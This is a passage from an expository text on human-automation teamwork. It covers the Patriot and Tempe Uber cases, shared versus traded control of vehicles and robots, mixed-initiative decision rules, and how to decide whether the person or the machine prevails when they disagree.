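These results make it hard to recommend a medium degree of automation as a safe compromise, since each increase in automation seems to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. A designer who worries about failures should let people keep choosing at least some of the actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how bad the consequences are, and the experiments can't determine either for a particular plant.

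### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify targets and fire missiles at them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system had classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the second, an American F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the system's human factors, reports that the units fired on 11 targets in all, so 18 percent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft.

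The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence department, called the missile defence a substantial success, counting eight successful engagements of ballistic missiles and one probable success. These nine missiles arrived among about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The system mistakenly fired on only two of these aircraft, or about one in every 20,500 flights, but because real targets were so rare, the two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of its engagements.

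The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. The air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The battery also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, when there would be little time to think, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

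Hawley found that overreliance had a long history. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. During design and testing, hardly anyone had examined which tasks automation left to the crew or whether the crew could do them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

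Hawley warned against putting too much of the blame on the crews, who had largely done what they were trained to do. The British inquiry pointed to more than one cause. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and misidentified the Tornado, and that a failure of the aircraft's own identification equipment had contributed. Overreliance therefore explains only part of what happened, because a more sceptical crew would still have had a faulty identification signal and weak links to other units.

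The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This is sensible only if they also get the time, information and training to use it. A crew that needs 20 seconds to decide whether to approve a shot but has only 10 will either hold its fire against a real missile or, more likely, learn to approve shots without thinking.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to take over if necessary, was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the findings of the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator.

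The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to investigators' findings reported by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", and so failed to predict her path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. During the 4.4 seconds in between, safety depended on the operator seeing the danger herself.

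The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of operator complacency, and that its failure to counter this contributed to the crash, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan.

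The timing of the crash does not fit well with vigilance wearing off. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* puts the crash about 19 minutes into the operator's drive, well within the half hour for which motivated people can usually keep watch. Someone who has started a video has stopped trying to monitor. A shorter shift would probably not have prevented the crash, but a second person in the car, or a camera that checked where the operator was looking, might have.

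The operator was responsible for the car's safety and had the authority to take over at any time. Uber had authority over how many people were in the car and what would happen if one of them stopped watching. The operator's failure and Uber's failure both mattered, but only Uber could correct its own for every car in its fleet.

### The dispute over levels of automation

Both cases raise doubts about how useful the ten levels are to a designer. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues, who work on robots that cooperate with people, criticised levels of automation as a guide to design. They objected that the levels divide functions between person and machine but leave out how the two depend on each other while they work.

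Two controllers that ask the operator for approval before opening a valve are both at level 5. Suppose one displays only the request and an "OK" button, while the other also plots the last hour's temperatures, marks the sensor whose readings may be wrong and lets the operator try a different setting first. The second is probably much easier to supervise, but the scale doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, knowing the level of automation would not have shown Uber that the operator at Tempe needed a warning when the car's software kept changing its classification of what was ahead.

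In a reply to Kaber, another critic of levels, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental results to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a result from a laboratory task may not carry over to a power station. This is a serious problem for applying the meta-analysis directly, but it gives no reason to expect the opposite result in a real plant.

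Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped create. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design. Other defenders point out that nobody intended the levels as rigid design criteria, and that engineers need some way to picture their choices.

The defence of the levels and stages holds for a few uses. To apply the levels, a designer has to state what happens if the person does nothing, and the stages show whether the person still chooses any actions. Neither helps much with designing the screen and alarms or with training, and Johnson and colleagues are right on those points. The levels and stages also can't solve the basic problem that a supervisor gets little practice at the task. To stay in practice, the person has to keep doing part of the work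 while the machine is running.

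## Shared control: person and machine act at the same time

In shared control, the person and the machine work on the task at the same time, which keeps the person in practice. With RIO, a robotic arm for bone surgery, the surgeon moves the arm to guide the cutting tool, and the arm resists only when the tool starts to leave the planned area. An earlier robot, ROBODOC, works under supervisory control, cutting the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it.

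### What the definition rules out

Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control requires the person and the machine to act at the same time on a task that either could do alone. This excludes traded control, warnings, stability systems, and decision aids such as navigation apps, which suggest turns but don't steer.

The boundary of shared control is not entirely sharp. Abbink and colleagues count an exoskeleton as shared control even when it lets a worker lift a load that no one could lift unaided.

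They also ask that each party sense directly how the other is changing the joint action, without waiting to see what the vehicle does. The two main ways of sharing control differ most on this point.

### Blending two commands

In input blending, a computer takes the person's command, u_h, and the machine's command, u_a, and sends the vehicle a weighted average:

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_a

The person's weight, α, runs from 0 (the machine alone) to 1 (the person alone). Suppose a driver wants to steer straight ahead, at 0°, while the machine's target is 10°. The car steers at 2.5° if α is 0.75 and at 5° if α is 0.5.

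Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the driver steers left around a fallen tree and the machine steers right, averaging the two commands equally sends the car into the tree. *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, by Musić and Hirche, cites a mathematical proof that this can happen.

Abbink and colleagues object that blending leaves the final authority with the machine, and that it hides what the machine is doing unless the designer adds feedback. They think it may still work well where the automation is always reliable. In heart surgery, researchers have tried robots that move their instruments in time with the heartbeat, so that the surgeon can operate on what looks like a still heart. Blending might be useful here because the surgeon has no reason to feel or resist the instruments' added movement.

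### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control (from the Greek for touch), the person and a motor both push on one control, such as a steering wheel. Each acts roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its own target angle, θ_h for the person and θ_a for the machine. The stiffness of each spring is K. The wheel settles at the angle θ where the two pulls cancel:

K_h(θ_h − θ) + K_a(θ_a − θ) = 0

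Solving for θ gives

θ = (K_hθ_h + K_aθ_a)/(K_h + K_a)

Suppose again that the driver wants 0°, the machine's target is 10°, and the machine's stiffness is 2. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of the two stiffnesses affects the angle.

| Driver's stiffness, K_h | Where the wheel settles | How hard the machine pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (arms tensed) | 2.5° | 15 |
| 1 (arms relaxed) | 6.7° | 6.7 |
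| 0 (hands off) | 10° | 0 |

The formula is the same weighted average as before, with K_h/(K_h + K_a) in place of α. But the driver now sets the weight from moment to moment by tensing or relaxing the grip and arms. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compare this to two people moving a piece of furniture. The driver also feels the disagreement, because the machine pushes harder the further the wheel is from its target.

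Stiffening alone never brings the wheel all the way to 0°. A driver with a stiffness of 6 has to aim at −3.3° to hold the car straight, and must keep pushing for as long as the machine's target stays at 10°. The spring model leaves out the wheel's inertia and the forces from the road, but it explains much of what drivers like and dislike about sharing control.

### The Delft debate

Over ten years of student lectures, three researchers with ties to Delft University of Technology debated whether drivers should share steering with the car or trade control back and forth. In the version de Winter and colleagues published in 2022, Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

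Abbink blames inattention and fading skill on trading control rather than on automation itself. A driver who always holds the wheel can feel what the machine is about to do, notice when it reaches its limits and correct it without switching it off. Skill should also last longer because the driver never stops steering. Abbink supports this with a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering ran off it. He accepts that trading works in aviation, where trained pilots fly in pairs and usually have more time. He would also trade control in a car once the manufacturer is willing to take responsibility for the automation.

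De Winter replies that keeping the driver in the loop also keeps the driver's errors. He thinks the benefits over manual driving are too small to justify this. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with guidance and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with guidance (113.3 km/h instead of 105.7 km/h), which may have cancelled out any safety gain.

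He also doubts the argument about skill. Studies of how people learn movements have found that physically guiding them does not help and may hinder learning. Nobody has shown that drivers lose skill more slowly when they share control than when they trade it.

De Winter used results from another simulator study, in which a car had to swerve around a pedestrian, to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies. He assumed that the automation would steer correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 percent. He estimated 10 collisions with the machine in full control, 55 with shared control and strong guidance, and 228 with shared control and weak guidance.

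This is a good argument against sharing control in the last second before a crash. It applies less to the hours of ordinary driving before that, when the main worry is that the driver has stopped watching. Abbink wanted to leave emergency braking out of the debate, since it acts only when the driver can no longer respond, and de Winter accused him of excluding a counterexample. A designer doesn't have to take a side, because a car can share the steering on an ordinary road and still brake by itself in an emergency.

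Petermeijer argues that the choice between shared and traded control depends on the complexity of the environment. Traded control is better on a motorway, where the automation can usually recognise its limits early. Mercedes-Benz, for example, limited its system to certain motorway sections and speeds of up to 60 km/h so that it could give the driver ten seconds' notice. Shared control is better in moderately complex traffic, where the automation may fail without notice, because a driver who is already steering can correct it at once. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to switch off even a shared system.

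This seems right, but it is a hypothesis. Petermeijer drew his curves of performance against complexity from general reasoning, and they will shift as automation improves. He also points out that there is little evidence for Abbink's central claim, since a driver could have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else.

### What a fair comparison needs

Most experiments cannot settle the debate because they compare shared control with manual control. Abbink and colleagues made this criticism in 2018 and applied it to their own work too. They added that researchers usually test a system only on the task they built it for, a "rather self-confirming" approach that does not reveal the system's limits.

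*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating signals for drivers of automated cars, summarises three earlier studies that compared haptic steering with manual driving. In one, with 1.4 seconds left before contact, the hit rate was 15.2 percent with shared control and 21.2 percent with manual driving. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it doesn't help a designer choose between shared and traded control, because there is no figure for traded control.

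A fair comparison uses the same steering algorithm for both arrangements. Otherwise, one group may do better only because it had better software. A fair comparison also includes conditions the designers did not plan for and uses a realistic estimate of how often the automation fails.

The automation's failure rate can determine whether shared or traded control leads to fewer collisions. Suppose, using invented figures, that shared control leads to 2 collisions in 1,000 normal drives and 50 in 1,000 drives in which the automation fails. For traded control, the figures are 1 and 300. Traded control then has half as many collisions as shared control if the automation never fails, but six times as many if it fails on every drive. The two are equal when the automation fails on one drive in 251, so an experimenter could make either one have fewer collisions by choosing how many failures to include.

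### Side-by-side driving experiments

A few studies have directly compared shared control with traded control. In one, drivers near Minneapolis used either adaptive cruise control or an accelerator pedal that pushed back as they got closer to the car ahead. They preferred the pedal in heavy traffic, mainly because they had to keep switching the cruise control off and on. In a 2022 test-track study described by de Winter and colleagues, the automation used the same algorithm for both arrangements and steered close past a parked car. Drivers who traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those who shared control had to push against the wheel, but drivers still preferred sharing.

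The arrangement people prefer is not necessarily the safest. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured collisions as eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles, three times under each of three arrangements. These were haptic shared control, an "autopilot" that drivers switched off with a button, and an "active safety" system that took the wheel from the driver when it predicted a collision. On each run, the driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the machine could not detect two others. The table shows how many obstacles the vehicle hit.

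| Arrangement | Both could detect it | Only the machine could | Only the driver could | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |

When driving alone, each party hit every obstacle it could not detect, which made up 20 percent of the total. All three teams did much better. But teamwork also created errors. The teams hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both parties could detect, while neither party hit any of these when driving alone.

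Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The collision totals are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. Drivers had fewer collisions in total when sharing than with the autopilot, but not with obstacles that only the driver could see, where sharing should help most if it keeps drivers alert to the machine's failures. They hit two of those obstacles when sharing and one with the autopilot. They steered around them more neatly when sharing, typically 2.87 metres from the centreline compared with 3.15 with the autopilot.

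The drivers also knew that the machine would miss two obstacles on every run. Expecting a failure every 45 seconds gave them a good reason to keep watching, so the autopilot probably did better here than it would on a long, uneventful drive.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked how much control drivers feel they have. Twenty-four people drove four trials with each arrangement in a simulator, overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of these trials, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision, which the driver had to step in to prevent. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control.

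The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood what they wanted. Drivers commented that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go increased it. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university, and the researchers deliberately used simple versions of both arrangements. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control. The study is therefore more useful for learning what annoys drivers about shared control than for deciding which arrangement is safer.

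More recently, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, taught people to drive a simulated racing car with steering guidance that faded as they improved. At the highest setting, the motor cancelled out the learner's push on the wheel. At middle settings, the automation could still finish the course alone, but less well. At zero, the learner felt only the simulated road through the wheel. People trained this way drove better and more consistently than those who practised alone or had full assistance throughout.

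This result partly supports de Winter's suspicion that people learn poorly from constant guidance. It also shows that shared control can build skill if the guidance fades. However, the experiment did not include traded control, and a training course is very different from years of commuting with a lane-keeping system whose guidance never fades.

### A robot arm that makes mistakes

*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023) compared shared and supervisory control of a remote robot arm. Thirteen participants moved three coloured objects into matching boxes while watching through cameras. Under manual control, they did the whole task with a hand-held controller. Under what Lin and colleagues call shared control, they moved the arm close to an object and pressed a button, and the robot then grasped it. Under supervisory control, the robot did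 the whole task, and the person approved its actions and corrected mistakes.

When the robot made no errors, supervisory control was much faster and easier:

| Measure | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload score people reported | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Share of time looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |

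Twelve of the 13 participants preferred supervisory control, even though they paid less attention to the task.

Lin and colleagues then programmed between one and three errors into the six actions of each trial. The robot might choose the wrong object or box, or miss its grasp. Participants failed in 5 of 78 trials with shared control and 7 of 78 with supervisory control, too small a difference to favour either. Three errors in a trial generally made the work slower. Twelve participants still preferred supervisory control if errors were occasional. If errors were frequent, five preferred it and five wanted manual control.

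Twelve participants were more willing to use the automation when it missed a grasp than when it chose the wrong object, because a missed grasp took less effort to correct. Making errors easier to correct may therefore improve work with an unreliable robot as much as changing who controls it.

These results are weaker evidence against shared control than they appear. The person moved the arm and then the robot grasped the object, so they took turns for most of the task, which is closer to traded control under Abbink and colleagues' definition. The work was also unhurried, and most participants were experienced video game players. Petermeijer's argument would also support leaving more to the machine when the task is simple and the robot can wait for a correction. Some participants said they felt more engaged and better able to notice errors under the shared arrangement.

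### Signs that sharing is failing

The clearest sign of trouble is the driver and the motor pushing the wheel in opposite directions. A car can record how often, how hard and for how long this happens. Brief opposition is normal, since drivers correct the machine this way. If it happens at the same bend every day, the machine's target path probably differs from the one the driver prefers. Abbink and colleagues recommend basing the machine's steering on how people drive, which should reduce such conflicts. But predicting what a driver wants will never work perfectly, and the two will still push against each other when only one has planned a lane change.

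The record also has to show whether the person or the machine was right. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, most collisions under active safety happened when the machine tried to steer around an obstacle that the driver could not see. Drivers often refused to let go of the wheel. A weaker motor would have made the car more comfortable but collisions more likely, so the designer also has to decide whether the driver or the machine should prevail.

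The opposite problem is guidance so gentle that the driver can't tell whether it is on. If the driver follows the machine's path closely, the wheel barely pushes. De Winter points out that this can cause mode confusion, and that Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights and warnings in addition to the forces on the wheel.

The driver may not find out until the guidance suddenly stops. In the earlier example, the relaxed driver's wheel settled at 6.7°. Suppose that is the right angle for a bend. If the motor cuts out, the wheel returns towards the driver's own target of 0° and the car runs straight on. If the driver was instead resisting the motor, with tensed arms aimed at −3.3° to keep the car straight, the same failure makes the wheel jerk 3.3° in the direction opposite to the motor's push.

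Fading the guidance over a few seconds gives the driver time to adjust, but a broken sensor or motor may not allow a gradual fade. The drivers in the 2008 experiment coped with a silent failure before a curve, but that was only one situation. A designer can test a new system in a simulator by cutting the guidance without warning, both while drivers are relaxed and while they are pushing against it, and measuring how far the car strays before they correct it.

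## Equal authority: either party may start, ask or refuse

Under equal authority, either the person or the machine may start an action or refuse one, and neither strength nor rank decides the outcome. By contrast, when a driver and a motor push on the same steering wheel, the harder push counts for more. Few machines have equal authority with people, although engineers often call machines partners or teammates.

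### Three kinds of equality

People who call a machine a partner may mean that it can take the initiative, that it can refuse, or that it has the same standing as the people in the team. A party has initiative if it can start an action or raise a question without waiting for a command. It can refuse if it can withhold its part of the job and the other party cannot simply force it to comply. Equal standing requires more, because neither party can outrank the other and both must be full members who make commitments and answer for breaking them.

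| Example | May start or ask | May refuse | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar program that offers to book a meeting | Yes | No | No |
| A microwave oven that will not run with its door open | No | Yes | No |
| A junior doctor who can query an order and decline a dangerous one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two architects who own a firm together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The oven refuses only in the sense that its designers made it withhold an action, and the same goes for more elaborate machines.

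Equal authority requires that either party can take the initiative or refuse, and that neither outranks the other. It doesn't require both to answer for the result, so a machine could have equal authority without equal standing. Designers usually give machines much less than either. Mavridou and colleagues describe the control of a robot team as a two-way negotiation, but in their scheme people set the limits and the robots work within them. Another of their six categories reserves ultimate authority for people.

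### A robot that asks for help

In *Collaborative Control* (2001), Fong developed an early design that gave a machine initiative, for driving robots from a distance. Normally, the person commands and the robot obeys. Under collaborative control, the robot also asks the person questions when its software cannot interpret a scene or choose what to do. The robot can then use the person as a resource, much like a sensor. Fong (2002) called the two "partners (if not peers)", so he claimed initiative for the robot but not equal standing.

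Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight volunteers use a handheld computer to drive a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory, in sessions of about an hour. When the robot had a question, such as whether it could drive through a gap, an indicator blinked on the screen. The driver had to notice it, open the question and stop driving to answer. The experimenters secretly caused some of the questions by feeding the robot false sensor readings or stalling its motors by remote control.

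Some drivers stopped whatever they were doing to answer, while others ignored the indicator for long periods. One driver grew tired of the questions and stopped replying, until the robot would not move without an answer. The robot could therefore ask questions and, to a limited extent, refuse to act. Another volunteer, a professor, said, "The robot seems to decide how to use me."

Drivers also gave very different answers to the same question. After a simulated rise in temperature, the robot stopped and asked each driver for a new safety limit. The designers wanted the driver's judgment about heat, but two drivers set the limit as high as they could so that the robot would not interrupt them again. A third raised it only slightly and expected another question later.

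Repeated questions made this worse. The battery voltage dipped whenever the robot turned on the spot, so the robot kept asking about low power. One driver compared the questions to spam and assumed that each new one was the same as the last. Fong and colleagues suggested software that accounts for timing and the user's preferences. A simple version would store the driver's answer and ask again only if the voltage fell further.

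Fong and colleagues concluded that the robot's questions helped novices understand its problems, while experts were less satisfied because they tired of answering. The study did not compare this robot with one that asked nothing, so it cannot show that the questions improved the driving. It is better evidence that people stop cooperating when a machine asks too often.

The drivers and the robot also used their initiative differently, with the drivers mostly giving commands and the robot asking questions. Drivers could ask the robot three questions about its condition and progress, but only one of them did so more than once. Several said they saw no need, since the screen already showed whether a command had worked.

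### A rule for acting, asking or waiting

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software may take the next step, so the software needs a way to decide when to act. Horvitz (1999) proposed a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

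The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value for the user. Suppose that a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 20, a question costs 2 and waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are:

Act: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Ask: 10p − 2

Wait: 0

The formula for asking assumes that the user answers correctly and that the program acts only after a yes.

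| Probability that the user wants the action | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.5 | −5 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |

Asking is better than waiting when 10p − 2 > 0, or p > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 30p − 20 > 10p − 2, or p > 0.9. The program should therefore wait below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.9, and act above 0.9. If it cannot ask, it should act above two-thirds and otherwise wait.

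These thresholds move when the values change. If the user is busy and the penalty for asking a question is 5 instead of 2, the program should ask only between 0.5 and 0.75. If the penalty is above about 6.7, it should never ask. Horvitz expected the values to vary with the user's attention. He also studied when to make an offer. People spent longer reading long messages before they opened the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

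Fong's drivers show what happens when the assumption about answers fails. Suppose the user ignores half the questions but still finds them distracting. Asking is then worth only 5p − 2, so the program now asks only when p is between 0.4 and 0.72. When p is 0.8, it now acts without asking. Ignoring questions therefore leads the program to do more on its own, which is tolerable for a calendar but not for a machine that could hurt someone. The designer of such a machine can require an answer before it acts.

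The rule also depends on the accuracy of p. If the program estimates p at 0.95 for actions that users want only 80 percent of the time, it acts and gains an average of 4, but asking would have gained 6.

LookOut let users set the values or choose the two thresholds directly. They could also start the program by hand or dismiss it. LookOut could take the initiative, but users had the authority to decide how much, and nothing in the rule allowed the program to refuse a command.

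### What partnership requires

An automated system needs more than a good rule for interrupting people to be a partner. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people work together. They enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and keep the cooperation from breaking down. Anyone about to leave the agreement has to signal it. For example, a driver rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving.

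Partners must also be able to predict and direct each other, and they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which showing an important event on a large shared display did not make it common ground. The brigade commander still called one of his staff to make sure the man had noticed the event, because he could not tell from the display.

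The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines, which must, for example, show their intentions, interpret people's signals, negotiate goals and keep down the effort of coordination. Some of these demands conflict, since a machine that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder for the operator to predict. Fixed alarm thresholds are also a poor way to manage attention because they tend to trigger too early or too late. This is a reason to vary thresholds with the situation, as Horvitz did.

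Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced the basic requirements to two. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Johnson and colleagues, the critics of levels of automation, made observing, predicting and directing the three requirements of a method they call coactive design. The designer breaks the job into steps and asks who could do each one and who could help. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct for that help to succeed.

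A short version of this check has six questions, three for each party. In the invented example below, a worker and a robot carry a large pane of glass through a workshop.

| Requirement | Can the worker do this to the robot? | Can the robot do this to the worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Yes: a display shows how firmly it grips the glass | Partly: it senses a stumble through the glass, but not tiredness |
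| Predict | Yes: it projects its next turn onto the floor | No: it learns of a turn only when the worker pulls |
| Direct | Yes: a button on the frame stops it | No: it says "stop", but the worker wears ear protection |

The right-hand column shows two faults in this robot. A designer who looked only at the middle column would miss them and approve it. Both faults are easy to fix. The worker could choose the route on a screen before lifting the glass, and the robot's handle could vibrate to signal for a stop.

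The job also suits equal authority, because either party can safely refuse to go on. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 trips involve a real hazard, and that each party misses 10 percent of hazards and stops needlessly on 5 percent of safe trips. If only the worker may stop, two hazards get through and there are 49 needless stops. If either may stop and their errors are independent, only 0.2 hazards get through, but needless stops rise to about 96. Letting both parties refuse therefore prevents 1.8 accidents per 1,000 trips but adds about 47 delays. The benefit is smaller if a shelf blocks both parties' view, because they will then miss the same hazards.

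This calculation works because standing still is safe. In an aircraft that is running out of fuel, refusing to change course is dangerous, so giving both parties a veto would not protect anyone.

### What the experiments compare

An experiment to test whether a flat team outperforms a hierarchical one would give both teams the same machine and change only who may overrule whom. Most research on human-machine teams has had other aims. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) cites a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 empirical studies. Most were laboratory studies that used games, such as simulated command posts and emergency rescues. In one widely used simulation, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer photograph points from a drone. Most studies were also short, so they show little about how a team develops over months.

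In some experiments of this kind, a hidden person plays the machine, in what researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. It lets them study teamwork with machines that nobody can build yet, but the hidden person has ordinary human understanding and can pick up on hints. The results therefore show how people treat something they believe is a machine, not how well a real machine would perform. Tsamados and colleagues do not report how many of the 76 studies used the method, so it is hard to know how far the findings apply to real machines.

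*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, compared two ways of delegating work to uncrewed naval boats, with an interface for each. With task delegation, the system proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. With goal delegation, the operator set goals and the system chose and started the tasks, which the operator could stop only after they had begun. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither design was clearly better throughout.

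The researchers then combined the two designs. In the mixed version, the system interpreted its sensor data and carried out routine manoeuvres by itself, while the operator approved actions that affected safety. Two more experts assessed this version and also preferred different degrees of automation for different steps.

Four opinions are a reasonable basis for improving a prototype, but the study did not measure whether any team performed better. It also did not test a flat team, since both original designs kept the operator in charge. Even the operator's power to refuse was weaker than the term "human-approved" suggests. In the detailed plan for the mixed version, these actions go ahead after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out, so an operator busy with another boat would approve an action by failing to notice it.

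These studies don't show how rank itself affects results. A direct test would also have to include both cases where only the machine is right and cases where only the person is right. With just one kind of case, the party that was right would seem better suited to having authority.

### Whether a machine can be a full team member

In *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) object to treating a machine as a full member of the crew in a nuclear power station's control room. They argue that designers can give automation the authority to act, but people always keep the responsibility. Automation also does not care about the consequences of its actions, and is less able than a human crew to innovate when events depart from the plan.

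Joe and colleagues object on the assumption that only someone who can bear responsibility can be a full member of a team. This is plausible if full membership means equal standing, but people can contribute to a team without equal standing. A control-room trainee may spot a fault and speak up long before being made answerable for the plant. Klein and colleagues thought that machines might eventually be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be. Joe and colleagues are therefore right about standing, but their argument does not rule out giving a machine initiative or the power to refuse.

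They also had a practical worry that designers borrow a simplified picture of human teamwork and then expect machines to fit it. Users can make the same mistake. One of Fong's drivers assumed that the robot asked only when it urgently needed help, although some of its questions made little difference to its operation. The repeated questions also gave the impression that the robot would keep asking until the driver gave in, when the cause was cautious safety software. Calling such a machine a teammate could easily encourage these misunderstandings.

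Tsamados and colleagues accept that a machine cannot be morally accountable. They base their case for teamwork on the difficulty of controlling foundation models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many tasks. A supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like to notice when something is wrong. But a foundation model can respond to the same request in different ways, and its range of possible outputs is almost unlimited, so nobody can list in advance when a person should step in. These models are also poor at recognising tasks that are beyond them.

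A model may depend on a person to phrase the request, check the answer and try again. An engineer might ask for a maintenance schedule, see that the model has assumed the wrong pump, correct it and get a better schedule. Here the engineer starts the work, rather than watching a process and interrupting it when it fails. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that control of such AI comes from what the person and the machine do together. They call this positive control, whereas negative control means stepping in after something has gone wrong.

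Equal authority describes work with a chatbot better than supervision does. It is less convincing for AI agents that work for hours between instructions, because the person goes back to watching and intervening. The unpredictability that makes foundation models hard to supervise also makes them difficult partners, because partners have to be able to predict each other. Tsamados and colleagues concede that a shared understanding of the task is probably the hardest requirement for these models to meet, and they expect that supervision may return if developers build more predictable AI.

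The argument also gives little support to equal authority, because two parties can shape a result together even if one of them can stop the work at any time, as editors and writers do. If a designer lets the workshop robot refuse a task and the worker cannot overrule it, the worker is in the same position as the reactor operator during a trip, and should not have to answer for a late delivery that the refusal causes.

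## Deciding who prevails in a disagreement

When a person and a machine disagree, the system's design determines whose choice takes effect, even if no one considered this beforehand. A designer has four basic options.

| Rule | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person always prevails | A driver brakes, and the cruise control switches off | The person is mistaken, asleep or too slow |
| The machine always prevails | A factory press will not close while a sensor detects a hand | The sensor is wrong |
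| The machine prevails only in stated emergencies | A car brakes by itself just before a collision | The machine reacts to an emergency that does not exist |
| Either can force a safe stop | A worker and a robot carry a pane of glass, and either may halt | Stopping is dangerous, as it is in flight |

### Weighing the two errors

To choose between the first two rules, a designer can compare what each party's mistakes cost. Suppose that exactly one of the two is right, and let p be the probability that the machine is wrong when they disagree. The machine should prevail when

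p × (cost of the machine's error) < (1 − p) × (cost of the person's error)

Suppose the probability p that the machine is wrong in a disagreement is 0.3, and that the machine's error does 10 units of harm and the person's does 2. The average harm is then 3 if the machine prevails and 1.4 if the person does, so the person should prevail even though the machine is right in 70 percent of disagreements. With these levels of harm, the machine should prevail only if p is below 2/12, or about 0.17.

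The value of p is easy to get wrong because it differs from the machine's overall error rate. Suppose a machine and a person each make the same 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. The machine is wrong in 1 percent of them and the person in 3 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree 394 times, and the machine is wrong in 97 of those cases, or about a quarter, even though it is 99 percent accurate overall.

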